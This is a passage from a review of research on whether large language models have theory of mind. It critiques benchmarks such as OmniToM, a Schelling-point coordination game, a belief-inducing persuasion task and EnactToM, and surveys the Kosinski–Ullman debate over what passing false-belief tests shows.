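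The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because, as in the original faux pas test, a model that always assumed ignorance would score 100%. This may be how Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8% while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. The set needs true-belief controls, such as a story in which Mary opens the can first. These might show that some of the apparent gap between knowing and applying comes from a bias toward assuming ignorance, which helps with the awareness question but not the others.

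"Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since paying was sensible given what Mary knew but turned out badly. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, which suggests that most people understand the word as intended.

### The same choice in two settings

Someone who understands how beliefs and desires lead to action should be able to apply that understanding in an unfamiliar setting. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this using two settings with the same design in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, so the results are for a model that is long out of date.

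In the first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives what Jason believes is in each container, which fruit he likes and what is really there, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 situations. In the second setting, Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and every fruit situation has a film counterpart.

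Muchovej and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in the reverse direction, giving it Jason's choice and asking it to infer his beliefs, his desires or both, as in inverse planning. They then measured how well its answers in one direction predicted its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o predicted or inferred | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
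| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Within each setting, GPT-4o's predictions of action best matched a formula that accounted for beliefs, desires and costs. A tester who used only one setting could have concluded that GPT-4o reasoned much as people do.

The two settings are not quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that holds both fruits, but if he dislikes romance, he can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, so he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. This affects 18 of the 243 situations, a noticeable number given that the fruit version calls for the distant basket in only 36. This difference may have lowered the correlation for actions, but it is unlikely to explain why the correlation for desires is as low as 0.18.

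In a further test, Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted the same action. Its scores fell short of the near-perfect agreement they required. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", but falling short of near-perfect agreement does not establish that.

### Listing every belief in a story

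A model can also be inconsistent within a single story. In an example from *OmniToM*, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet also attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob can't believe that, because he doesn't know she moved it. The usual question about where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

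In *OmniToM*, models list all the relevant beliefs in a story, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, and then label them. Its reference lists contain 22,343 beliefs from 895 stories. The best F1 score for listing beliefs was 61.6%, and the best accuracy for labelling them was 86.0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after agreeing most closely with human annotators on 21 other stories. There is no definitive list of the beliefs that matter in a story, and a model loses points for a sensible belief that Claude left out, so the best model's score doesn't mean it missed 38% of what the characters believed. A more informative result is that scores dropped when models had to go from the facts of a story to how each character interpreted them.

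### Picking the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a game called EAST. Each copy gets a profession, and both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them. In EAST, the best choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt gives both players this information.

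| Condition | Expected word | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| The tailor knows the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to choose a tailor's word, and the tailor can work this out |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

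Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them small, in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most other models chose it in about 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, most models chose it in 10% to 30% of games if prompted to think about the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

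The main error was treating private knowledge as shared. When the players had unequal knowledge, the tailor often chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew who the tailor was. When neither knew the other's profession, players tended to choose the word for their own, although the other player could not guess it. In many other failed games, the written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but they still chose different words.

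The expected answers are less certain than those of a transfer story. When neither player knows the other's profession, "bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the other words, but "stitches" also stands out because it connects "scalpel" with "fabric". Two players who both chose "stitches" would win the game, but Rocca and colleagues would count the result as accidental. A player could also choose "bicycle" by looking for the odd one out, without considering what anyone knows.

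Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it generated the scenarios, choosing words whose associations it presumably shares. It judged the models' reasoning too. The study used only ten scenarios and had no human players for comparison, and Rocca and colleagues describe it as a pilot.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared how well models track other people's knowledge and their own. The model plays a character on a team of two, against another team of two. It reads about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. The text leaves out what happens in the room while the model's character is outside. This removes a common objection to story tests, that the model always knows everything.

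At the end, the model is told which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. The model can first ask someone what is in the container or tell someone, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing any.

| Who must answer | What that player knows | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Missed a change and is wrong | Tell |
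| Teammate | Is right about the contents | Pass |
| Opponent | Missed a change and is wrong | Pass, or lie |
| The model | Stayed until the last change | Pass |
| The model | Left while others were still in the room | Ask teammate |

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well on every task. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The newest models matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising that they might have missed something themselves. When models could reason first, the best were close to perfect on every task.

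Adding more changes in what a character knew lowered the scores of models that answered without reasoning, while adding irrelevant events mostly didn't. This is good evidence that the better models were tracking who knew what, not just handling a longer text.

Two control experiments help show where the failures arise. In one, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. In the other, the story stayed the same, but the model answered a question about someone's knowledge or belief instead of acting. Both tested a few of the more successful models, which did not write out their reasoning. The table gives the average percentages of correct responses.

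| Task | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of who knows what | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Teammate's true and false beliefs | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 (false beliefs only) |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 | Not asked |

When models had the list, they nearly always chose the right action for a teammate, so they understood the rules and could act on them. They could also say what a teammate with a false belief thought. But when they had to work out the belief and act on it in one step, they chose the right action only 64.3% of the time. This resembles the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, but the comparison is uneven because the belief questions covered only false beliefs, while the models' typical mistake was to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed.

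The models' trouble with their own knowledge seems to come before any choice of action, because they also did badly when simply asked about it. But the scoring of this task has a flaw. Suppose a player saw a stapler go into a bag before leaving, and let p be the probability that it is still there. Passing and then answering "stapler" earns p points on average. Asking an honest teammate earns

1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.

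Asking is therefore better only if p is below 0.5, that is, if the contents have probably changed. Other people staying in the room doesn't establish this, so a model that passes instead of asking may have made a sensible choice. Ackerman writes that the point values were arbitrary. The human players usually asked, as intended, and the direct questions carried no penalty, so the finding doesn't rest on the scoring alone. Reducing the penalty for asking to a tenth of a point would still make the test fairer.

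### Producing a belief in someone

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief test by having the model produce a belief instead of inferring one. For example, the model may have to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms but can't tell them anything. The characters obey every instruction and otherwise only watch.

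Combining 120 goals with five settings, including a hotel and a military base, produced 600 tasks. The hardest tasks combined three goals, some of them about second-order beliefs. Each task had a matching set of questions about a story in which the same goal comes true, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

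| Model | Achieved the goal by acting | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Three of the four models were much better at answering questions than at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to outperform the human group, though its scores varied more between settings than people's did. The comparison with people is rough because the 40 participants dragged items around a screen while the models worked in text.

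GPT-5's success at one version of a task was a weak predictor of its success at the other. It achieved 74 goals whose questions it had failed, and it failed both versions of 28 tasks, when about 21 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems presented as actions. Another possible reason is that a model can choose a simple series of events when it acts, while the questions are about a story that a program has written.

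A model can give a character a simple false belief by acting out the Sally-Anne story, so data contamination can help it on action tasks as well as on question answering. Goals that involve several characters' beliefs provide better evidence, because a move that deceives one character may undo what another is supposed to believe.

### Working together in a house

The most complicated of these tests, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), takes place in a simulated three-dimensional home. Teams of mostly two or three agents are given household tasks in which each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only another can reach it. A task counts as complete if everything ends up where it should. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what their partners know.

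Juneja and colleagues emphasize the results on the harder of two sets of tasks. None of the seven models completed any task in that set on all three attempts, yet they averaged 45% on the questions about knowledge. The results differ on the easier set. The table shows average success on a single attempt, in percent.

| Model | Easier set: task | Easier set: questions | Harder set: task | Harder set: questions |
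|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the easier set, both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both. The large gap on the harder set is partly due to how Juneja and colleagues made that set. A coding agent wrote new tasks from examples, and models had failed 90% of the examples used for the harder set, compared with 80% for the easier one. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete but not for hard questions. The score of zero for three successes in a row also adds little, since a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would succeed three times running in about 1 case in 3,300.

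An agent can fail a household task because it gets lost or can't pick something up. To exclude such failures, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all the private information revealed to every agent, and rejected any task the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. But agents who know everything don't need to send messages, so the check doesn't test whether they can plan how to use a few messages.

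The researchers read the records of 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with knowledge and coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet to use but said so only after its partner had put the object on the wrong one. It may not have realised that its partner didn't know, or it may have realised this but delayed the message. In another, an agent wasted a message on someone it couldn't reach, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the rules than a mistake about beliefs.

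### Separating belief errors from planning errors

A model placed inside the scene is less able to pass by recognising a familiar question, and its mistakes about other people's knowledge have consequences. But acting correctly takes more steps than answering correctly. The model has to work out a belief, remember its own goal, understand the rules and choose well, and a single score doesn't show which step failed. The right action also depends on prices and on how sensibly the other players behave, so the reference answer is easier to dispute.

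A tester can recover much of the lost detail by giving the same scenario in three forms. Suppose the model plays Mei, who wants Ravi to find the folder quickly, and sending him a message takes a little effort. The first prompt asks where Ravi thinks the folder is. The second states what he believes and asks the model whether to send the message. The third asks for the same decision without stating his belief.

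| Question about belief | Action with the belief stated | Action without help | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model doesn't work out what Ravi believes |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It misunderstands the rules or chooses badly |
| Right | Right | Wrong | It can work out the belief but doesn't use it unprompted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The question misleads it, or it acts by a shortcut |

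The shortcut in the last row could simply be to always send the message. To detect this, the tester needs a true-belief control in which Ravi watched the move, so that telling him is wasteful.

The right action must also depend on what the other person believes, not only on what the actor knows. *Doing Things with Words* includes a scene in which someone says "Can you open the window?" and the handle is broken. In the three versions that don't state what each person thinks the other knows, a listener who knows the handle is broken should say so, and a listener who doesn't should try the window. The speaker's knowledge doesn't change either action, so a model could choose correctly in all three without attributing any belief to the speaker.

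## What a passed test is evidence for

Suppose a model passes a well-controlled false-belief test and altered versions of it, and tells Ravi where the folder is when he needs to know. Researchers could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the model has theory of mind, because some care only whether it responds as a person would, while others want to know how it produces its responses.

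### The standard used for children

When a six-year-old passes a false-belief test, psychologists conclude that the child can attribute false beliefs. Kosinski applied the same reasoning to models in the first version of his study, from February 2023. In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must reconsider the tests. Ullman understood Kosinski to accept the first option.

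The later version is more cautious. Kosinski considers three explanations for correct answers: the model has memorized similar stories, it answers correctly by chance or from cues in the wording, or it tracks what the characters believe. He thinks the first two probably account for some answers, and he leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind. He is more confident that it matters if a model behaves *as if* it had theory of mind. Following Alan Turing, he thinks the difference between this and actually having it means little in practice. A machine that can track people's beliefs will be better at advising and deceiving them, regardless of how it tracks them.

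Kosinski also answers the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language either. Kosinski agrees that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but compares the room to a single neuron, not to a whole network. He thinks a Chinese speaker's brain would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind if tiny rooms replaced all its neurons and did exactly what the neurons did. In his view, theory of mind must therefore appear somewhere between a single room and the full network of rooms.

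The argument gives a reason to think that a machine could have theory of mind, but not that a machine that passes the tests already has it. Kosinski leaves open whether a machine would pass the tests before or after it gained theory of mind. Ullman also believes that silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, so the two disagree about the evidence, not about what machines could ever do.

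### Why the same score can mean different things

Ullman rejects both options in the dilemma. People judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. It is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording that a motion detector sets off. Similarly, he thinks a test can be valid for children but not for models, because children have had far less language input than models and are probably built differently.

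Bayes' rule shows why this need not be a double standard. A result multiplies the odds that the test-taker tracks beliefs by

P(result | it tracks beliefs) / P(result | it does not).

Suppose, using invented figures, that any test-taker who tracks beliefs passes 90% of the time. A child who doesn't track them, and has never heard such a story, might pass 10% of the time. A model that doesn't track them, but has read thousands of such stories, might pass 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the test-taker tracks beliefs by 9 for the child but only by 1.5 for the model. Good controls can make the model's pass stronger evidence. If they cut its chance of passing from 60% to 5% when it doesn't track beliefs, and from 90% to 80% when it does, a pass multiplies the odds by 16.

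Ullman also recommends starting from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people tend to see minds where there are none. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to distrust a score that a program calculated.

Psychologists can learn about human theory of mind from a model's pass without deciding whether the model has theory of mind itself. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* treats a model's probabilities as a measure of how well patterns in language predict an answer. If these patterns fully explained people's answers to false-belief stories, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what the character saw still affected people's answers after accounting for these patterns, human theory of mind would seem to need something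 more, such as non-linguistic experience or an innate ability.

### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "having" theory of mind. It could mean that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it also reaches them by the same computation. A still stronger claim is that this computation is inverse planning, based on a causal model of how mental states produce actions. Muchovej and colleagues had this kind of coherent causal model in mind when they checked whether GPT-4o reasoned the same way about fruit and films.

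Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show how the first two meanings differ. In this test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

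Hu and colleagues think that most evidence for theory of mind in models concerns whether their answers match people's, while most evidence against it is meant to show that models compute their answers differently. If so, both sides could be correct. But this explains only part of the disagreement, because Ullman's altered stories also produced answers that didn't match people's, and Kosinski's third explanation is a claim about computation. Ullman and Kosinski also disagree about how wide a range of stories a model must handle.

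Correct answers to a wide range of questions can be evidence that a model computes its answers instead of looking them up. A table of answers for multiplying every pair of three-digit numbers needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. If a story has 12 steps and any of 10 events can happen at each, there are a trillion possible stories. A model that does well on a random sample of them can't have memorised all the answers. It could still be using a simple rule, like the one that answers 95% of HI-TOM questions, so the tester also needs controls for such rules.

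A sequence of choices can also reveal more than a total score. Sohail and colleagues fitted several formulas to the choices people and models made in their inspection game. In one, the player learns only which choices have worked. In another, the player predicts the opponent's next choice from past ones, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's own choices. The third fitted people's choices best. The researchers also report signs of such reasoning in language models, though these signs varied with the developer and the model's size. But the best-fitting formula is only the best of those they tried, and a different process could produce similar choices.

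In *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose a separate name for an ability that resembles the human one in performance but differs in its internal process. They base this distinction partly on differences in how people and models develop. But two systems can learn in different ways and end up using the same procedure, so the name assumes part of what is in dispute, namely that the internal processes differ.

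### Having beliefs and attributing them

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, which is a different question from whether they can attribute those states to others. SymbolicToM records who believes what in graphs but doesn't want anything, and an animal could want food without attributing beliefs to anyone. A passed false-belief test therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a mind.

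Goldstein and Levinstein's standard has two parts. The first, internal representation, requires a model to have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what it does. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules. Probes of its internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can then edit that activity and check whether the model's moves change to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein think models meet this part.

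The second part is a stable disposition to act, which requires a model's outputs to be consistent enough that pursuing goals explains them best. They find the model's behaviour in games to be suggestive but inconclusive evidence of this disposition.

Both parts can serve as a standard for attributing beliefs. A model would need an internal state that records where Ravi thinks the folder is, and that state would have to guide its actions reliably in different settings. Probing and swapping experiments have come close to showing such a state in small models, but the tests of action give little reason to expect that most of the models tested would reliably act on one across settings.

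### Whether one failure refutes an ability

Kosinski objects to drawing conclusions from a few failures. He argues that failing some tasks doesn't prove that there are no tasks a model can solve, or show how common such tasks are. He adds that no experiment can prove that a model lacks theory of mind. But Ullman doubts that models track beliefs when they solve these tasks, and a failure can be evidence about that. If a model scored 50% on 10,000 new two-option questions, this would be good evidence that it wasn't tracking beliefs, though not proof that it couldn't.

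A person or model can have an ability without always showing it. Kosinski gives the example of underprivileged children who got an intelligence-test question wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. Ullman's own multiplication example supports the same point when applied to people. If someone who knows how to multiply got 213 × 261 wrong in their head, as they may well do, we would let them work it out on paper rather than conclude that they had memorised a table.

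A failure is weaker evidence against belief tracking when a model that tracks beliefs would also be likely to fail. Suppose a model that follows the familiar script gets the question about Mark, who moved the cat himself, wrong 90% of the time, and one that tracks beliefs gets it wrong 5% of the time. A wrong answer is then 18 times as likely from the model following the script. When the question involves a transparent bag, a model following the script might fail 95% of the time, and one that tracks beliefs but has a poor grasp of what people can see might fail 60% of the time. That failure is only about 1.6 times as likely from the model following the script.

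A model's failure is weaker evidence that it follows a script if people fail the same item. If half of them do, and a model that tracks beliefs would find the item equally hard, one failure can favour the script explanation over belief tracking by at most 2 to 1. Repeated failures count for more, although failures on ten items about transparent containers may all have one cause. Hu and colleagues point out that models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, so human errors don't remove the case against the models.

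Wording can cause failures too. In one altered story, a hard drive holds audio files but, "confusingly", has a label that says "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues suggest that "confusingly" leads readers to expect a mistake, even though the engineer has no reason to make one. They also warn that as models improve, testers will write more complicated stories to make them fail, and these may increasingly test memory or physical reasoning. Such tests are acceptable for deciding whether to release a product that could harm its users, since the product has to cope with complicated situations, but they make the results harder to interpret for someone studying theory of mind.

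### Whether a general mechanism is enough

Sahin and colleagues found that a model used many of the same parts to handle outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. The complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell had already objected to Kosinski's first results on similar grounds. According to HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?*, she thought the results showed only that models can track variables in simple stories, and that calling this theory of mind was "vast over-interpretation".

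Scores on the contents and transfer tasks correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models Kosinski tested. He takes this as a sign of a single underlying factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs. But most of the models solved no tasks, so the correlation depends heavily on the few that did. General skill with language could also raise both scores, so these data don't settle whether the models can detect false beliefs.

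Still, using a general mechanism doesn't rule out tracking minds, just as using ordinary addition doesn't stop an accountant from tracking money. If a model uses Alice's outdated belief together with her desires to predict what she will do, revises that belief when someone tells her the truth, and allows for Bob being wrong about what she believes, then it is treating her as more than an old record such as a photograph, which has no desires and can't be told that things have changed. If the model can only report the old location, Mitchell's description fits better.

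### The dispute over chimpanzees

Psychologists faced a similar problem with apes. In experiments from 2000 onwards, low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food took account of what a dominant rival could see. They may have understood that the rival hadn't seen some of the food, or they may have followed a rule such as "a rival goes for food that was in front of it". Any success of this kind can be explained either way, because a rule linking what was in the rival's view to what the rival does next predicts the same behaviour. In 2015, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes wrote that there was still no consensus on whether any animal attributes mental states.

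One proposed remedy is a barrier whose effect the animal can learn only from its own experience. In the original proposal, a chimpanzee tries on two mirrored visors of different colours, one of which it can see through. It then chooses which of two people wearing the visors to beg from. Since it has never watched anyone act while wearing them, it can't have learned a rule about how wearers behave. Early attempts with chimpanzees failed.

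In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used a similar idea in a false-belief test with great apes. Some apes learned that a new barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through it. Both groups then watched a person behind the barrier while an object moved. The apes that had learned it was opaque tended to look towards where the person would wrongly search. This is better evidence than success with a familiar barrier. But a sceptic can still say that the apes learned which barrier blocks a straight line to an object, then applied a rule they already had about rivals with a clear line to food.

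Making a container transparent isn't enough to apply the remedy to language models, because they have read many descriptions of glass. A closer version would use invented words. The model plays a character who steps behind each of two screens, a "dorrel" and a "pelm". It receives reports of events in the room while behind the pelm but not while behind the dorrel. The text never says which screen people can see through. Ravi then stands behind one of them while Mei moves the folder from the drawer to the cabinet. The model should predict that he will look in the drawer if he was behind the dorrel and in the cabinet if he was behind the pelm. Half the runs would swap the screens' names.

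A model could not pass by relying on anything it had read about dorrels. It might still pass by applying a general rule, learned from text, that whatever hides things from one person hides them from another, though applying that rule is already close to attributing a point of view. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Ackerman found that models often don't recognise that they themselves have missed something.

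### The exchange in PNAS

Kosinski's study appeared in PNAS in late 2024, and in July 2025 the journal published a letter about it by Pang and colleagues. They compare the problem with research on animals, where, under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not credit a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain the behaviour. They concede that the rule may lack justification, but say that overlooking learned associations is also a mistake.

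Some researchers suspect that developers explicitly trained or engineered newer models to solve false-belief tasks, because scores jumped so suddenly. In their view, a model that infers a false belief even when the container is transparent, and the person can see what is inside, would show evidence of that training. But a model could also fail this test because it learned the pattern from ordinary training text, or because it didn't understand transparency.

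Pang and colleagues also propose trying to improve older models' scores without changing their parameters. They say a large improvement would suggest that patterns in the training data are enough to explain success. But it could equally mean that the older models already had an ability that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

Their more basic point is that models learn from text written by people who have theory of mind, so a model might pass by reproducing patterns in that text. Kosinski treats the same fact as support for his view. He argues that theory of mind may emerge because models learn from stories about people with mistaken beliefs, and that children seem to develop it partly through such stories too. Learning from examples therefore can't disqualify a model by itself. It matters whether what the model learned also works when the stories look very different, and Pang and colleagues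 ask for tests of this.

### What would settle the matter

Kosinski argues that large, well-controlled samples can settle whether a model behaves as if it had theory of mind. He doesn't offer a test for whether it actually has theory of mind, and he would not accept any number of failures as proof that it doesn't.

Pang and colleagues would accept several kinds of converging evidence if it ruled out simpler explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the model itself has beliefs and desires, and they would want behaviour stable enough that the model's goals best explain it.

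Ullman would not be satisfied with any test score alone and would want to know what process produced the answers. He suggests combining language models with explicit models of how people reason about minds, which would make at least part of that process known from the start.

Hu and colleagues want testers to use open models that stay fixed, because companies can keep correcting closed models on the stories they fail. A model corrected this way may pass only because it has learned those answers. Testers should also measure how people do on the same items and include controls for any other skill an item requires. Researchers could then look inside the model for representations of beliefs, desires and goals that produce its answers in the way a theory of human reasoning predicts. But psychologists still disagree about whether people reason backwards from a causal model of minds, imagine what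 they would do themselves, or go more directly from what they see to a judgment about someone's mental state. Until psychologists know which, nobody can establish that a model reasons the same way.
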